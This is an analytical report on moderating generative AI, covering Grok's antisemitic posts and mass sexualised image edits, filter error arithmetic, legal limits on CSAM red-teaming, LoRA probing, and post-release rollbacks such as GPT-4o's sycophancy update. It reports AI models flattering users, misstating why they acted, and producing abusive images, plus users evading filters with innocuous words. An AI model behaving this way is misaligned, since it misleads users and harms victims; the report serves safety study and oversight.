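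The training data probably gave Grok the ability to write antisemitic posts, and the instructions made such posts much more likely. The timing is strong evidence that the instructions were the trigger, since the failure began and ended within a day and training data cannot change that fast. Removing the instruction was a fragile fix because it left the ability in place, and another careless instruction could bring it out again.

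An operator's prompt is also a weak safeguard against harm. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, an instruction not to discriminate worked when the request was simple but failed when the researchers added ordinary details about a company. Hall told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and only predict the next word. Operators should therefore treat each prompt change like a software change, with a second person's approval, a test on a fixed set of requests and a quick way to undo it.

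Publishing the prompt helps outsiders check such changes only if the published text includes everything the model receives. In July, the trouble came from instructions that other software added. Later that month xAI reported that Grok 4, a newer version, had called itself "MechaHitler", a name that did not appear in its system prompt. According to the company, the model had searched the web for its surname and found a meme about the earlier scandal.

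A chatbot can be wrong about the cause of its output, so investigators still need to read its instructions. In May 2025, Grok told a user that its creators had instructed it to discuss white genocide, which was roughly right. But in August, it gave users a political explanation for its brief suspension from X, and Musk said it did not know the reason.

### Filters

A filter scores each request or output and blocks those above a threshold. It makes mistakes when its training examples leave something out, such as a new slang word or a language with little online text. Operators usually discover these mistakes when users complain about blocked requests or when harmful items appear in public.

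Two rates describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of harmful items it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. The filter's effect on users also depends on how much of the output is harmful before filtering.

Suppose a system produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 3% are harmful, and its filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter catches 28,500 of the 30,000 harmful outputs and lets 1,500 through. It also blocks 9,700 of the 970,000 harmless outputs, so about three quarters of everything it blocks is harmful.

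If only 0.1% of the outputs are harmful, the same filter lets 50 of the 1,000 harmful outputs through and blocks 9,990 harmless ones. It blocks 10,940 items altogether, and just 950 of them are harmful. More than nine in ten blocked items are now harmless, even though the filter is exactly as accurate as before. In general, the share of blocked items that are really harmful is:

recall × h / (recall × h + false positive rate × (1 − h))

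where h is the harmful share of all outputs. When h is very small, even a low false positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. An operator that automatically banned everyone whose output this filter blocked would mostly ban innocent people.

A filter with 95% recall may also be less safe than it sounds, because users can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who made 14 attempts would succeed about half the time. The true chance may be higher, because users learn from each refusal which wording to avoid. Counting how often an account triggers the filter is therefore more informative than looking at each request alone.

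### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more harmful outputs but also blocks more harmless ones. The next table shows three settings of an invented filter, again for 1,000,000 outputs of which 0.1% are harmful.

| Setting | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful outputs that pass | Harmless outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 |
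| Strict | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting stops 150 more harmful outputs and blocks 8,991 more harmless ones, or about 60 for each extra harmful output stopped. Moving from the middle to the strict setting stops only 40 more harmful outputs and blocks another 39,960 harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each extra harmful output stopped.

The operator has to decide whether one more harmful output is worse than 60, or 1,000, unnecessary refusals. To prevent one crude joke, even 60 refusals are probably too many. To prevent one fake nude of a real person, 1,000 refused edits may be justified, because each refused user loses a minute and the victim may suffer for years. A single threshold for all kinds of harm will therefore be wrong for most of them.

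The right setting also depends on who is using the system. If 3% of outputs were harmful, moving from the middle to the strict setting would wrongly block only about 32 more outputs for each extra harmful one stopped. A stricter threshold can therefore make sense for accounts that have repeatedly asked for abusive material, or for a feature that attracts such requests.

A second, slower check can improve the trade-off. Suppose the operator uses the middle setting and sends the 10,940 blocked items to another filter, which confirms 95% of the harmful ones and releases 90% of the harmless ones. The number of harmless outputs blocked falls from 9,990 to 999, and the number of harmful ones that pass rises from 50 to about 98. The lenient setting alone blocks as many harmless outputs but lets twice as many harmful ones through. The calculation assumes that the two filters make different mistakes.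 Filters trained on the same examples may well make the same mistakes, and the second will then help less.

### How well current filters perform

Published results for general-purpose filters are often much worse than the rates in these examples. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4 (2025), a filter that anyone can download, reports a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% on the company's English test. For requests that included one image, recall was 41% and the false positive rate was 9%. These tests probably contained many difficult cases, so results on ordinary traffic may be better. But if the 11% rate held, a service with a million harmless outputs would block 110,000 of them.

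Filters made for images alone do better on their developers' own tests. In *ShieldGemma 2*, Zeng and colleagues at Google (2025) report that their filter caught about 90% of sexually explicit images and that about 88% of the images it flagged were explicit. The second figure depends on the mix of images in the test. If half the test images were explicit, the filter would have wrongly flagged about 13% of the rest. At that error rate, in a service where only one image in a thousand was explicit, fewer than 1% of the flagged images would be explicit.

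The best published results come from filters that target a narrow subject. In 2025, Anthropic tested a filter called Constitutional Classifiers on attempts to get information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons out of Claude. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. A 2026 successor uses a first check that takes little compute and a more thorough second one, and refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

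Operators should not expect the same accuracy from filters for hate speech or intimate images. Almost nobody has a good reason to ask for instructions for making nerve gas, whereas historians and satirists regularly need hateful language. Intimate images are also hard to filter because a picture does not show whether the person in it consented. An operator should measure recall and false positives on a sample of its own traffic, separately for each language and type of harm. The sample should include some items that the filter let through, because reviewers who see only blocked items cannot estimate how much harmful content the filter misses.

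### Product design

A product's design can make a moderately unreliable model much more dangerous. Grok's replies went straight onto X, so people could read them before anyone at xAI had. If Grok had shown each reply only to the user who asked, the same instructions would have produced the same text, but fewer people would have seen it, and it would have become public only if the user chose to publish it. Tay's "repeat after me" function was a similar mistake.

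Design faults often show up when people cause harm with ordinary features and no clever wording. An operator can fix them by changing the feature, for example by sending automatic posts through a short delay and a filter, limiting how many a bot publishes per minute, or keeping text from strangers' posts separate from the instructions the model is supposed to follow. After the July posts, xAI said it would block hate speech before Grok posted it. American Action Forum also quotes Musk's admission that Grok had been "too eager to please". This trait matters more in a bot that thousands of strangers can address in public than in a private writing tool.

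The evidence for these measures comes mainly from incidents, so it is weaker than the experimental evidence on fine-tuning. Still, a delay before automatic posting probably would not have made the July incident worse. The main drawback of a delay is slower replies.

### What testing before release can establish

Testers can look for all these faults before release. In red teaming, they imitate people who want to misuse the system. In *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, the industry body Tech Coalition advises companies to base such tests on how offenders really behave and to repeat them as tactics change. Testers should use the finished product with its real prompt and context. A test of Grok's model alone might have missed the July failure, which depended on instructions from another program and on the posts Grok was answering.

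Even if a model produces no harmful output in n independent tests, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 clean tests, for example, the rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 harmful outputs per million. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a company would need about three million clean tests, and the result would apply only to the kinds of request it had thought to include.

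A sensible operator releases a new version to a small share of users first and watches the results before releasing it to more. This gradual release finds faults that tests miss, because real users do things that no tester expected. Tests find other faults because testers can deliberately try rare and vicious requests.

### Why testing for CSAM is legally hazardous

A company can test whether its model will produce most kinds of harmful output by prompting it for them, but prompting a model for CSAM can itself be a crime. Suriyakumar and colleagues write that in several jurisdictions, including the US, even attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful, regardless of intent or success.

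The UK Home Office minister David Hanson wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the law blocked companies from testing whether their models could produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they tried. Developers therefore could not find out when safeguards failed or verify that a repair had worked.

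The problem is easier to avoid for NCII. A tester can use photographs of adult volunteers, with their permission, to check whether a system will undress them. The test is realistic because the system is not told that they agreed, and their consent removes the central element of the offence. Testers cannot do this for CSAM, because a child cannot consent and in the UK even a picture of an invented child is illegal.

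Because of the law, a careful company's lawyers may advise it not to test whether its model can produce CSAM, while offenders experiment freely. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, says in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that testers are working "with one hand tied behind their backs". Without such tests, a company may know that its filter blocked 10,000 requests but not what the model would have produced if the filter had missed them.

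### What the UK and others have done about it

The UK has gone furthest towards a solution. Section 111 of its Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the government to create a defence for organisations that it authorises to test AI systems. The defence can cover child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and advice on how to groom children. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* lists AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

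Under the plan in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the minister can attach conditions to a tester's authorisation and suspend or withdraw it. Testers may have to pay fees, and those who break the conditions could face a criminal fine. The government left the details to later regulations because the technology changes quickly and the list of testers may have to change too.

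An outside auditor may need the defence even without generating anything, because the Act also makes it an offence to possess a "CSA image generator", a model or program made or adapted to produce child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. An auditor who downloads a suspect model to examine it would possess what the law bans, although the UK government says the offence targets offenders and not ordinary AI developers.

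*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power to make the regulations has existed since June 29, 2026, but that the defence was not yet working in November. Most of these researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Until the government authorises someone, companies face much the same risk as before.

The scheme will also be voluntary. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that campaigners want safeguards to be mandatory. Their argument is strong, because the companies most likely to volunteer are those that already take the problem seriously. But a duty to test would be pointless until there are enough authorised testers, so the government was right to create the defence first.

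The US has no comparable exemption. Arkansas allows adversarial testing under its own law on possessing CSAM, but Tech Policy Press points out that this gives no protection from stricter federal law. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks state lawmakers for a safe harbour for good-faith prevention work, but such laws would remove only part of the risk because federal law would still apply. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow federal safe harbour instead.

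Legal protection for people who test AI models for harmful output should be narrow, because an offender could claim to be a tester. The UK's approach is to approve testers in advance, which makes such a claim easy to check but may exclude small companies and independent researchers. A law that protected anyone acting in good faith would cover more of them, but would lead to arguments in court about what a defendant intended.

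### Testing without making images

Developers can reduce the need for illegal images by testing parts of the system. For example, they can disconnect the image generator and check whether the filter rejects written requests. They can also use a harmless stand-in, as in the "child wearing glasses" experiment. Both methods leave some doubt about what the complete system would do.

Suriyakumar and colleagues developed another method, this one for LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that change a limited set of an AI model's weights. People share these files on websites for AI models. Hobbyists use them to give a generator a certain drawing style, and offenders use them to specialise it in CSAM. The website CivitAI reported hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs in a single month, far too many to examine by hand even if it were legal to try them out.

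An image generator normally starts with random noise and turns it into a picture in a series of steps. The researchers' method, Gaussian probing, uses the same process but stops short of a picture:

1. Add the LoRA to the generator and feed in random noise, without a written request.
2. At each step, record the activations in one or more of the generator's inner layers.
3. Average these over all the steps, and then over many different samples of noise.
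4. Give the averages to a classifier that has learned from LoRAs whose training material is known.

The LoRA's signature is the average of H(t, j), the activations at step t with noise sample j, over all T steps and all m samples. The program computes it without ever turning the activations into a picture. A LoRA trained on sexual images should shift this signature in a different direction from one trained on landscapes.

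To test the idea, the researchers trained 1,000 LoRAs on harmless images and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the training settings so that the classifier could not rely on them. They used 1,024 noise samples per LoRA and three image generators. They also used LoRAs from public websites and, through organisations with legal permission, some made to generate CSAM. They report that the method reliably separated harmful LoRAs from harmless ones.

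A simpler method, based directly on the LoRA's weights, sometimes scored higher in the controlled experiment. But this was partly because it relied on signs of which dataset a LoRA was trained on, which would not help against an offender with new material. Gaussian probing is therefore the more promising of the two, despite its lower scores on some models.

The method detects only whether someone trained a LoRA directly on the forbidden material. The researchers do not address cases in which an offender combines two LoRAs that each look harmless, or merges a LoRA into a complete model. The method also does not show whether an ordinary generator, with no add-on, would produce CSAM on request, so developers still need a lawful way to test that.

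## Stopping or restricting a system its operator still controls

Testing before release misses some faults, so operators also need ways to restrict a system that people are already using. The best-known account of why this is difficult is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the historian of science David Collingridge. He argued that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

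In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) explains that Collingridge's main example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have altered its design and use, but they could not foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the problems are obvious, but other technologies have come to depend on the car, so changing it means changing them too.

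Many risks of generative AI systems became apparent only after wide deployment, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026). Google, for instance, learned from the public that Gemini was generating images of Black Nazi soldiers.

The claim that control is slow applies less to hosted models. Nobody could redesign the world's cars overnight, but Microsoft withdrew Tay about 16 hours after its launch, and an operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. However, the services that come to depend on a model do become entrenched. A two-year-old model is as easy to switch off as a new one, but by then a bank may be using it to answer customers and a school to mark essays. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) warns that generative AI is spreading so fast that it may become entrenched before anyone has examined it properly.

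Collingridge thought it hopeless to predict a technology's effects, so he advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply. An operator can follow this advice by keeping the previous version of a model ready to run. Croy objects that such flexibility costs money, and that someone who can predict nothing cannot know how much to spend on it. But he also thinks few technologies are so unfamiliar that people can predict nothing about them. For example, the effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of a car in 1908. Similarly, after Tay and Grok, an operator can expect some users to try to make its chatbot post abuse, and can budget for it.

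### Five ways to restrict a running system

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the restrictions a company can impose after release into five classes. It mainly covers catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but the same controls work for abusive content. The ratings in the table are rough estimates for a hosted chatbot or image generator whose operator has already built the necessary controls.

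| Restriction | Speed | Harm to innocent users | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| On users: ban some accounts, or admit only approved ones | Minutes for a ban, days or weeks to vet people | Low for well-founded bans, high if only approved users keep access | Abusers who open new accounts, and faults that appear without any abuse |
| On frequency: cap requests or posts per hour | Minutes | Moderate, mainly for heavy users | Harm that takes only one output |
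| On capabilities: switch off a feature or filter more output | Minutes to hours, but weeks if the model needs retraining | Moderate to high, since everyone loses the feature | The same abuse through another feature |
| On uses: forbid certain applications | Days to weeks, because someone has to check what customers do | High for the customers affected, none for others | Customers who conceal what they are doing |
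| Shutdown | Minutes to hours | Highest | Published output, and copies that others hold |

Bans are the most precise of these measures, provided the evidence is good. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests and a typical user makes 50 requests a month. If the operator bans users after one blocked request, about 40% of innocent users will lose their accounts within a month (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If it waits for five, the share falls to about one in 7,000. These figures assume that the filter's mistakes are independent, but they often aren't. For example, a shop that sells swimwear may trigger the same filter every day. The operator can suspend an account automatically, but a person should review the case before the ban becomes permanent.

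A frequency limit works best against harm that depends on volume. Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute, or 96,000 in 16 hours. At one a minute, it would have posted fewer than 1,000, and a few employees could have read them all. But a limit of ten images a day hardly affects someone who wants one fake nude of a colleague.

An operator can restrict a system's capabilities, as Google did in 2024 when it stopped Gemini from generating images of people. This ended the historically inaccurate images, but it also blocked harmless requests, such as a picture of a family for a birthday card. Operators can also stop customers from fine-tuning a model, or make a chatbot forget earlier parts of a conversation, which helps when users wear down its safeguards over many messages.

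Restrictions on use require the operator to know who its customers are. They are more useful against a company that has built a nudification app on the operator's model than against individuals, because the company could lose its contract.

An operator can also choose how far to take a shutdown. It can withdraw the current version, withdraw older versions that may share the fault, cut the power, destroy the weights, or forbid a relaunch until an independent reviewer approves it. For harmful content, withdrawal is usually enough. Destroying the weights would add little protection unless someone might steal them or the operator might be tempted to bring the model back.

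O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to combine these measures. If people are using an image editor to undress strangers, its operator could switch off edits of people for the public, keep the feature for studios that hold signed releases from the people they photograph, and ban the accounts responsible. The narrowest restriction that stops the harm is normally the best. But when the operator does not yet know how users are getting the images, it should restrict broadly and relax the restrictions later, because losing photo editing for an afternoon is a small harm compared with a few hundred more victims.

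### From preparation to follow-up

O'Brien and colleagues propose applying these restrictions in four stages borrowed from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is a useful test of the scheme because the company published a detailed timeline in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model was excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Slurs and pornography are different problems, but an operator would go through much the same steps to withdraw a model that produced them.

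In the preparation stage, a company decides which events should trigger which restrictions, who may order them, and what customers will use in the meantime. Deciding who may order them matters most when a fault appears at night and the chief executive is unavailable. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's "Andon cord", which any worker on the production line can pull to stop it. Amazon gave its customer service agents a similar power to withdraw a product after complaints.

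OpenAI could go back to the previous version of GPT-4o, but none of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the new version "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI launched it. Those users' approval was poor evidence of safety, because people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which it believes helped cause the problem.

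Monitoring combines automatic checks of requests and outputs, repeated tests of the live model, and reports from users and journalists. Staff must then separate real incidents from false alarms and from known events, such as authorised security tests. If there are too many false alarms, staff will start to ignore alerts, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses, such as extra filtering, and a high one for shutdown. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, finished on Friday, and then monitored it for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong.

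Carrying out a response involves containment, which keeps the harm from spreading, and remediation, which deals with its cause. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem quickly, and on Monday it began to restore the model's previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable, but recognising the fault had taken about three days. A better test would therefore have helped more than a faster rollback.

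In the follow-up, the company tests the repair, preferably with outsiders, tells its customers what happened and works out why nobody caught the fault earlier. It also needs a rule about who can approve a relaunch. Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, a week after withdrawing it. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block launches over bad behaviour even if the trial results looked good.

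### Why operators act late

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the GPT-4o fault was very easy to notice. Most harmful output reaches far fewer people, and those it hurts, such as a woman shown in a fake nude, may not learn of it for months.

Withdrawing a faulty model may break every product built on it, and some of the developer's customers will move to a competitor and stay there. Contracts may also guarantee a minimum uptime. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to reserve the right in their contracts to restrict a model, and to agree on a fallback for customers whose users could be hurt by an interruption. The fallback might be an older model, ordinary software or a person.

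Two of the quickest shutdowns were of Tay and Meta's Galactica, which nobody had had time to depend on. Galactica was a language model trained on material that included 48 million scientific papers. Meta released it in November 2022 with a public demo, which produced plausible falsehoods and sometimes highly offensive text. Meta took the demo down after three days, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, later said that Galactica had only ever been a research project and that the public had expected a product.

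Meta withdrew only the Galactica demo. This protected casual visitors from mistaking nonsense for science, but the team announced that researchers could still get the models, and The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* reported that the code was still available to anyone.

Galactica also illustrates the fear of losing to a rival. Two weeks after Meta withdrew the demo, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up. OpenAI warned users about this but left the system running, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. An executive who remembers both launches could easily conclude that Meta lost those users by being cautious, though that may not be true, because ChatGPT was a different product with wider appeal.

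Some companies also decide that a known harm is worth the money. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this with the tobacco industry, which kept selling cigarettes for decades after its own research showed they caused cancer. The temptation is particularly strong with fake nudes, because the victims are not customers. Agreements among developers could reduce the advantage of being the last to act, but unless a regulator or court can order a withdrawal, the decision rests with the company that would lose the revenue.

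The last reason for delay is organisational. A developer may run a model in its own app, sell access to hundreds of other companies and let a partner host a separate copy. A filter added to the app does not cover the other customers, and if a partner holds the weights, the developer needs the partner to act too. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep a record of who has access, how they get it and where each copy runs. Without this record, a developer could spend the first day of an incident locating copies of the model.

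### Repairing the model itself

Going back to an old version does not help if every version has the fault. Someone then has to repair the model, and a popular proposal is unlearning, which is meant to remove the effects of particular material from a trained model. Interest in it began around 2016, largely because of the European right to have personal data erased.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that people now use "unlearning" for two aims: removal, which takes the influence of certain training data out of the weights, and suppression, which keeps certain content out of the output, whatever the weights contain.

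A developer cannot find and delete a single photograph in a model's weights as they could in a database. The sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it, which is often too expensive for a large model. Some methods require less retraining, but only if the developer planned for them before training the original model. Others adjust the existing weights to approximate a retrained model, but researchers designed nearly all of these for simpler systems, such as programs that label a picture "cat" or "dog".

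Even perfect removal may not change the output. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw Mickey Mouse, because those pictures included people's own photographs of him. The experiment with "child wearing glasses" described earlier had a similar result.

Removing information from a model is even less useful when the model edits images. If a man uploads a photograph of his colleague, the model can generate a fake nude image of her even if she never appeared in its training data. Text models have the same weakness, because a user can include the removed information in the request.

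Suppressing unwanted content is usually cheaper than removing it from the training data and retraining the model. A developer can train the model further to avoid the content or edit its weights, and an operator can change the system prompt or add a filter. These methods can also target general kinds of content, such as nudes of real people, that do not correspond to any particular file in the training data. But the model may still be able to produce the content, and someone may find a way to make it do so. Bogen and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless, unrelated material restored dangerous biological knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned.

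Suppressing content can also reduce privacy, because a filter has to recognise whatever it blocks. Facebook once asked people to upload their own intimate images so that it could find and remove copies, a difficult request for anyone afraid of those images spreading.

Bogen and colleagues compare both methods with legal requirements in three fields. A privacy law may require a company to delete someone's data. California gives businesses 45 days to reply to such a request, extendable to 90. Suppression leaves the data's influence in the model, while retraining a large model for every request would be far too expensive. Retraining might also fail to protect the person, because a model can infer facts about them from data on similar people.

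Copyright law forbids output that is "substantially similar" to a protected work but allows some parodies, and no program can reliably distinguish the two. Harmless facts can also combine into dangerous instructions. To ensure that a model could never describe a toxic molecule, a developer might have to remove most school chemistry from it.

The same reasoning applies to intimate images, whose legality depends on consent. A developer cannot delete a lack of consent from a model's weights or detect it in the model's output. CSAM is a partial exception because the training images are themselves illegal. Developers may have to remove them and retrain, but the new model may still be able to generate such material.

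For most other harmful content, suppression is the better goal, because the victim wants the output to stop and cares little about what the weights contain. Bogen and colleagues suspect that many people who call for unlearning really want suppression. In the 2025 version of their paper, they doubt that the methods will improve much soon, and they advise judges and regulators to ask whether a company made reasonable efforts instead of demanding perfect results.

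Other results from 2025 and 2026 support modest expectations. Anthropic's filters greatly reduced the success of attempts to get weapons information out of Claude, but they had a narrow target. After a security company obtained sexualised and violent pictures from ChatGPT, OpenAI strengthened the image safeguards in June 2026, but the security company's researchers then found other ways round them, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). The obvious danger of a reasonable-efforts standard is that a company will install a cheap filter and say it tried. Regulators who adopt the standard should therefore ask for measurements taken after a safeguard has been repaired.

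### Checking that the harm has stopped

An operator's announcement is weak evidence that a repair has worked. The company behind Grok says it acted promptly to tighten protections on its image tool, but *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon are suing the company. A random sample of what the system delivers after the repair is much better evidence.

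If reviewers examine 3,000 random outputs and find nothing harmful, the 3/n rule used for tests before release again gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the harmful rate. (The rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n clean outputs in a row at a harmful rate of p, to 5%.) A service with a million outputs a day could therefore still be delivering 1,000 harmful ones daily. To lower the limit to ten a day, the reviewers would need to examine 300,000 outputs and find none harmful.

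This calculation assumes reviewers recognise every harmful item. If they recognise only 80%, the limit rises to 3/(0.8 × 3,000) = 0.125%, or 1,250 harmful items a day.

The value of a clean sample also depends on how common the harm was before the repair. If 0.5% of outputs used to be harmful, the reviewers should have expected about 15 harmful outputs in their sample, so finding none is strong evidence of improvement. If the old rate was 0.02%, they should have expected only 0.6, and the sample would be clean about 55% of the time even if the repair had done nothing.

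Sampling the outputs most likely to be harmful is more efficient. Suppose 2% of the million daily outputs are edits of photographs of people. A random sample of 3,000 outputs would include only about 60 of these. If the reviewers instead take all 3,000 from the edits and find nothing harmful, the limit on harmful edits is 0.1% of 20,000, or 20 a day. They should also take a smaller sample of everything else, in case people are abusing a feature that nobody suspected.

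Random samples measure ordinary use, so the operator also needs testers who try to defeat the repair. They should repeat the requests that caused the incident, then vary the wording and the language, within the legal limits on testing for CSAM described earlier. Abusers need time to get round a new safeguard, so the operator should repeat both checks after a week, after a month and after every update. Counting complaints also helps, although the number may fall only because people have stopped expecting an answer.

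A repair can reach one interface and miss another, so each of these needs its own sample:

- the website and the phone app, with and without an account
- any bot that posts publicly under its own name
- image, video and voice features, including those built into a social network
- the programming interface through which other companies use the model
- older versions of the model that customers can still select
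- versions that customers have fine-tuned
- copies that partners or cloud companies host
- internal test systems that could reach the public by accident

Finding no harmful content in 3,000 outputs from the app does not set an upper limit on the rate of harmful outputs from the programming interface, which may use a different filter or none. Some business customers will not let a developer read their users' outputs. The developer can then ask them to run the same check and report how many outputs they examined and how many they found harmful, since a report of "no problems" could be based on 50 outputs or 50,000.

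## A worked case: Grok's sexualised images, 2025 to 2026

In late December 2025, users of X flooded xAI's chatbot Grok with requests to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. A few users had been making such requests since at least May. xAI controlled the model and the chatbot's account, and its sister company X Corp. ran the platform, so together they could have used any of the restrictions described above. They took more than ten days to impose the first technical limits, and people were still making such images with Grok months later.

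### How the images spread

Users could tag Grok's account, @Grok, under someone's post and get a public reply, talk to Grok privately inside X, or use a separate app and website. xAI let the @Grok account generate images in March 2025 and edit images about a month later, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the report of an investigation under Canadian privacy law. In July, xAI introduced an image model that better preserved the face in the original photograph. On December 23 and 24, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those that other people had posted.

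To make and spread a fake nude, a user used to have to find a suitable tool, get a photograph of the victim, generate the fake in private and then publish it somewhere else. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that Grok combined these steps. The photograph was often on X already, and Grok's reply published the result, usually where the victim's followers could see it. David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told The Washington Post that Grok was "completely unlike" other image-altering services (*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*).

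Demand for Grok's images rose sharply on December 31, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Between that day and January 8, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

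The first restriction limited image generation by the @Grok account to paying subscribers. xAI dates this to January 8 and most news reports to January 9. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

Indonesia had already blocked Grok on January 10, followed by Malaysia on January 11 and the Philippines on January 16. The Philippines lifted its block on January 21 and Malaysia on January 23, after the companies promised or introduced safeguards. Indonesia restored access on February 1.

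The safeguards were incomplete. Conger and colleagues reported on January 22 that the @Grok account now ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that Grok's app and website still made sexual images in private. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reports that nine Reuters reporters in the US and the UK tested Grok with dozens of prompts after the new limits, and that it still produced sexualised images. In March, xAI limited the image tool in its app and website to paying users.

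IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that a WIRED investigation in June found Grok still hosting explicit fakes of prominent women. xAI removed the links the journalists had found. Finding these images online is weaker evidence that the new safeguards failed than generating new ones would be, since a picture online in June may date from January. But it suggests that xAI was not searching its own site thoroughly.

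### The companies' account

xAI and X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they had never intended Grok to make sexualised images of real people. They blamed "adversarial users" who had got round the safeguards with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". A filter that looks for the word "naked", for instance, will miss a request to dress a woman in dental floss.

The companies also argued that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate. The Privacy Commissioner disagreed, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business. Neither company had any process for checking whether the people in the photographs consented.

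xAI had foreseen this kind of abuse. Its privacy assessment of Grok mentioned that someone could use the model to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but it rated the risk as low because of the existing safeguards. xAI did not assess the @Grok account separately, on the grounds that the account only gave people another way to use existing features. This ignored the most important difference, which was that @Grok published whatever it made.

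The companies' explanation is therefore weak. Users did abuse the system, but xAI had described this kind of abuse in its own paperwork, and it had been happening in public since May. Virginia and Oregon, which are suing over the images, also allege that the companies chose weak safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

In March 2026, X Corp. said its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Privacy Commissioner replied that this meant little without knowing the starting number. If the starting point was the first week of January, half would still be a very large number. xAI gave no figures for its separate app and website.

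### Estimating the number of images

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X between December 29 and January 8, and judged 12,995 of them sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation:

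- 12,995 / 20,000 = 65% of the sample
- 65% of about 4.62 million images = 3,002,712 sexualised images
- 101 / 20,000 = 0.5% of the sample, which gives 23,338 sexualised images of children

Each image in the sample thus represents about 231 images on X. Random sampling error has little effect on the estimated total. With 20,000 images in the sample, the 95% margin of error on the 65% figure is 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images in 3 million.

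The estimate for children is much less precise because it depends on just 101 images. The random variation in such a count is roughly its square root, about 10, so the 95% margin is 1.96 × 10, or about 20 images. That is about a fifth of the count in either direction, so the estimate ranges from about 19,000 to 28,000 images.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) therefore overstates the evidence in stating that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. The true number could be several thousand lower. Also, CCDH counted sexualised images, including images of children in swimwear, and not all of these would meet the legal definition of CSAM.

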